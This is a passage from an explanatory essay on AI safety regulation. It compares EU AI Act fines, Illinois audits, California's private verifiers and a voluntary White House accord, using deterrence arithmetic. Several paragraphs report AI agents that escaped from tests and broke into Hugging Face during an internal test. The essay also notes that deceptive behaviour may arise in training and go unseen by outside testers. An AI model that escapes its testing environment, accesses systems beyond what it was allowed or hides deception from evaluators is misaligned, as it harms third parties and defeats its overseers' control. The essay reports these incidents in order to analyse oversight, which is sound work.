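| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, pay for a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Illinois Attorney General |
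| California SB 813 | Nothing, since audits are optional | Verifiers designated by the state | None for developers; a verifier can lose its designation | Government Operations Agency |
| White House accord | Keep promises on internal controls and outside auditors | Outside auditors | None | Nobody |

### What a 3% fine can deter

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million.

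Take an illustrative developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Suppose that skipping a safety evaluation lets the developer release a model early and earns it an extra $300 million. By the deterrence condition, the fine deters this only if

p × $1.5 billion ≥ $300 million

so the chance of a fine has to be at least one in five.

A one in five chance of a fine requires more than a one in five chance that somebody notices the breach. The Commission has to learn of the breach, prove that it was intentional or negligent, and decide to impose a fine. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the overall chance is about 22%, just above the 20% needed. If each succeeds half the time, the overall chance is 12.5%, and the fine deters only breaches worth less than about $188 million. These figures assume the maximum fine. If the Commission usually charged a third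 of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to be 60%.

A fine won't deter a breach worth more than the fine, even if the developer is certain to be fined. If an early release were worth $2 billion because it won the developer a whole market, a $1.5 billion fine wouldn't be enough. The Commission's power to restrict access to the model might deter the release. If the developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose $2.5 billion in sales during a three-month exclusion. But European customers would lose access to the model too, so the Commission might hesitate to use this power.

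### How the Commission learns of a breach

The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers legally binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

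In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests, including those that broke into Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. So p depends partly on how closely developers monitor their agents, since a developer that monitors less will find fewer incidents to report. The Commission can discourage poor monitoring only by treating it as a breach in itself.

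Reporting also has to be worthwhile for the developer. Suppose that a developer that reports an incident has a 10% chance of the maximum fine, $1.5 billion in the example, while one that stays silent has a 2% chance. Reporting then costs $150 million on average and silence $30 million, so a developer that considered only fines would stay silent. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for breaking a safety rule as for giving the Commission misleading information. For reporting to cost no more than silence on average, the Commission would have to limit the fine for developers that report to $300 million, a fifth of the maximum. For the same reason, Gans and Holden's agents needed a milder penalty for confessing.

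OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* questions how far the Act requires such reports. By early December the Commission had fined neither company. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies it had received on 24 November.

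The Act may not cover the break-in, because it exempts some research and development before release and the break-in happened during an internal test. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* recounts that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Enforcement also faces a political obstacle, because Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission therefore has reasons for leniency unrelated to the strength of its evidence, and developers that know this will expect a lower p.

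### Frequent checks and small fines in Illinois

Illinois did almost the opposite, with small fines and a lot of checking. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

Each of these developers must publish a framework on how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its own models, among other things (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. Developers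 must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from internal use (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The fines are too small to deter the $300 million breach, even if detection is certain. The Attorney General would have to prove 101 separate violations before the fines added up to that much. The fines may not even make the audit worthwhile. If a proper audit cost $2 million, a developer that considered only the $1 million fine for a first violation would save $1 million by skipping the audit. From the second violation onwards, the fine would be $3 million, and the audit would be cheaper.

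The total loss S can still be large, because the results are public. If a bad summary reduced the developer's $50 billion in sales by 1%, the developer would lose $500 million. But it would lose those sales only if customers care about the danger, and a business that buys an AI system to answer its phones may not care much about risks to strangers. Regulators elsewhere can also read the summary, so an Illinois audit could raise the chance of a fine in Europe.

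A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against a framework the developer wrote. The law specifies the topics the framework must cover, but vaguer promises are harder to breach. The audit will be a more reliable test of whether a company follows its framework than of whether its models are safe.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The EU and Illinois put these duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. A legislature could instead regulate the companies that adapt those models, such as one that sells software for doctors' clinical notes, an example Benjamin Laufer gives in Fast Company Middle East. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which weak rules of this kind can leave a product less safe than no rules. The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National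 Academy of Sciences*.

An upstream developer first decides how safe to make its model. A downstream company then adds as much safety as it wants and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. To put the paper's main example in round figures, suppose that each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company (x²/100) million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 50 cost $25 million.

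Without a rule, each company adds points until the next one would cost more than the $500,000 it brings in. Each stops at 25 points, so the product ends up with 50, and each company earns $18.75 million.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to have at least 49 points, one fewer than the 50 it already has. The upstream developer can now add nothing and leave all 49 points to the downstream company. Those points cost the downstream company $24.01 million and bring it $24.5 million, so it goes ahead for a profit of $0.49 million. The upstream developer gets its $24.5 million without spending anything, and the product is one point less safe than it was without the law.

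The upstream developer couldn't have done this without the rule. If it had added nothing, the downstream company would still have stopped at 25 points, and the upstream developer would have earned only $12.5 million. Other rules give these results, with profits in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Points added upstream | Points added downstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
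| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Product needs 49 points | 0 | 49 | 49 | 24.50 | 0.49 |
| Product needs 38 points | 0 | 38 | 38 | 19.00 | 4.56 |
| Model needs 50, product needs 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

A rule that requires 38 points does much more damage than one that requires 49. Below 37.5 points, the upstream developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Above 50 points, the rule can't backfire, because any product that reaches the market has to be safer than it would have been without the rule.

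Strong rules for both companies (last row) double the product's safety and raise both profits. The companies couldn't have agreed on this by themselves. If the upstream developer had voluntarily added 50 points, the downstream company would have added only 25 and earned $31.25 million, leaving the upstream developer with $12.5 million. The law requires each company to do its share of the work. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

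The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but in the paper's proof the companies renegotiate it once they know the rule, and safety still falls from 50 to 49. A later version of the model adds the product's performance as a second quality. Given costs of this general shape, a law can still backfire whenever the market alone would lead both companies to invest in both safety and performance. It can't backfire if it regulates only the upstream developer.

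Some of the assumptions are strong. Customers pay more for safer products, and penalties are strict enough that everyone complies, so the deterrence condition holds from the start. The downstream company can also make up for any safety work the upstream developer leaves out. This last assumption may be realistic for filtering bad medical advice, but no downstream company could have prevented agents from breaking into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. The result comes from mathematics and simulations rather than data on real products. It is a good reason not to regulate downstream companies alone, but it doesn't show that any existing law has made AI less safe.

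### Should private companies verify AI safety?

Someone has to check whether developers meet such rules, and governments may lack the expertise. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to check. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a similar plan. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes and criticises both. The government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed *independent verification organisations* check whether a developer achieves them. A developer that takes part gets some protection from lawsuits.

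Supporters expect verifiers to compete by developing better tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that the system would separate technical findings from political decisions. Scholl notes that Hadfield and Clark's plan would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties, while under Fathom's plan it could do little except stop working for the developer and lose the fee.

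California adopted a cautious version in September 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of an earlier draft. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. AB 1405, also signed that day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

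A developer might volunteer for an audit if it helped in court. If an audit lowered the chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit from 30% to 25%, it would save the developer $25 million on average. But a lenient audit would be worth just as much if the court trusted it equally.

Scholl compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Like Gujarat's auditors, the agencies could lose clients by being strict, and they gave their safest rating to bundles of loans that were riskier than the rating implied. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because a strict verifier can still lose the client the following year. Suppose losing a client would cost a verifier $20 million and losing its designation would cost $60 million. If a strict report would drive the client away, the verifier has a financial reason to be strict only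 if it would have at least a one in three chance of losing its designation after a lenient report.

The actual chance could be much lower. Scholl points out that the rating agencies' penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If California ends up with only three or four qualified verifiers, it may be just as reluctant to remove one.

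*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) also draws the parallel with rating agencies and adds that private verification would still need a powerful state to issue licences and force developers to open their systems. Stout prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks on customers who want access to the most dangerous capabilities. Those measures may work better against criminals who use AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving a customer.

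The usual remedy for the rating-agency problem is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of a package that made audits much more honest. Scholl objects that this remedy would also end the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That seems only partly right, because the state could give more assignments to verifiers whose earlier findings held up, so that they competed to be accurate. The harder problem is knowing which findings held up, because nobody can check the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a second team can measure a factory's smoke again. Two teams running the same tests may also miss the same danger.

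The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to avoid these conflicts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

AVERI has also tested a way to keep developers from seeing the questions in advance and training their models to pass them. In a 2026 pilot, it ran unused test questions on one of Google's smaller models inside protected hardware, which hid the questions from Google and kept AVERI from copying the model. The method still required some trust in Google, whose own services confirmed that the hardware was running the agreed code. AVERI also had to accept some code that it couldn't inspect.

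### What binds a voluntary promise

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord. It includes promises about internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so the legal part of S is zero. A company that broke it might still lose customers, staff or government work. But if the only consequence were a 10% chance of losing a contract worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, too little to deter a breach worth $300 million.

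Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier companies the weakest in design. The ratings are one person's judgement. Rost includes these commitments because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

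Such evaluators could see much more than a yearly auditor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that dangerous behaviour may appear during training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is what outsiders usually test. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, but MINT Research notes that the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. An evaluator who worked there permanently could follow a training run as it happened, if the company allowed it.

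Little except their reputations binds the two companies to these pledges. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic does little to deter Anthropic from sending its evaluators away, because OpenAI's obvious response would be to do the same, which would relieve OpenAI of a burden without harming Anthropic. A contract with the evaluators would bind each company more firmly, particularly if it fixed the evaluators' term, paid them in advance and let them speak to regulators without the company's permission. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds something serious has to weigh reporting it against losing access.

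The new laws could also penalize developers for breaking their pledges. Illinois requires a framework that covers outside evaluations. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its promise into that framework, an auditor would check it from 2028, and the company could be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. In Europe, outside testing of the most capable models is already a legal duty. A developer could use its embedded evaluators to show the Commission that it was meeting this duty. If it sent them away, it might have to explain why to the Commission, which can fine it 3% of its turnover.
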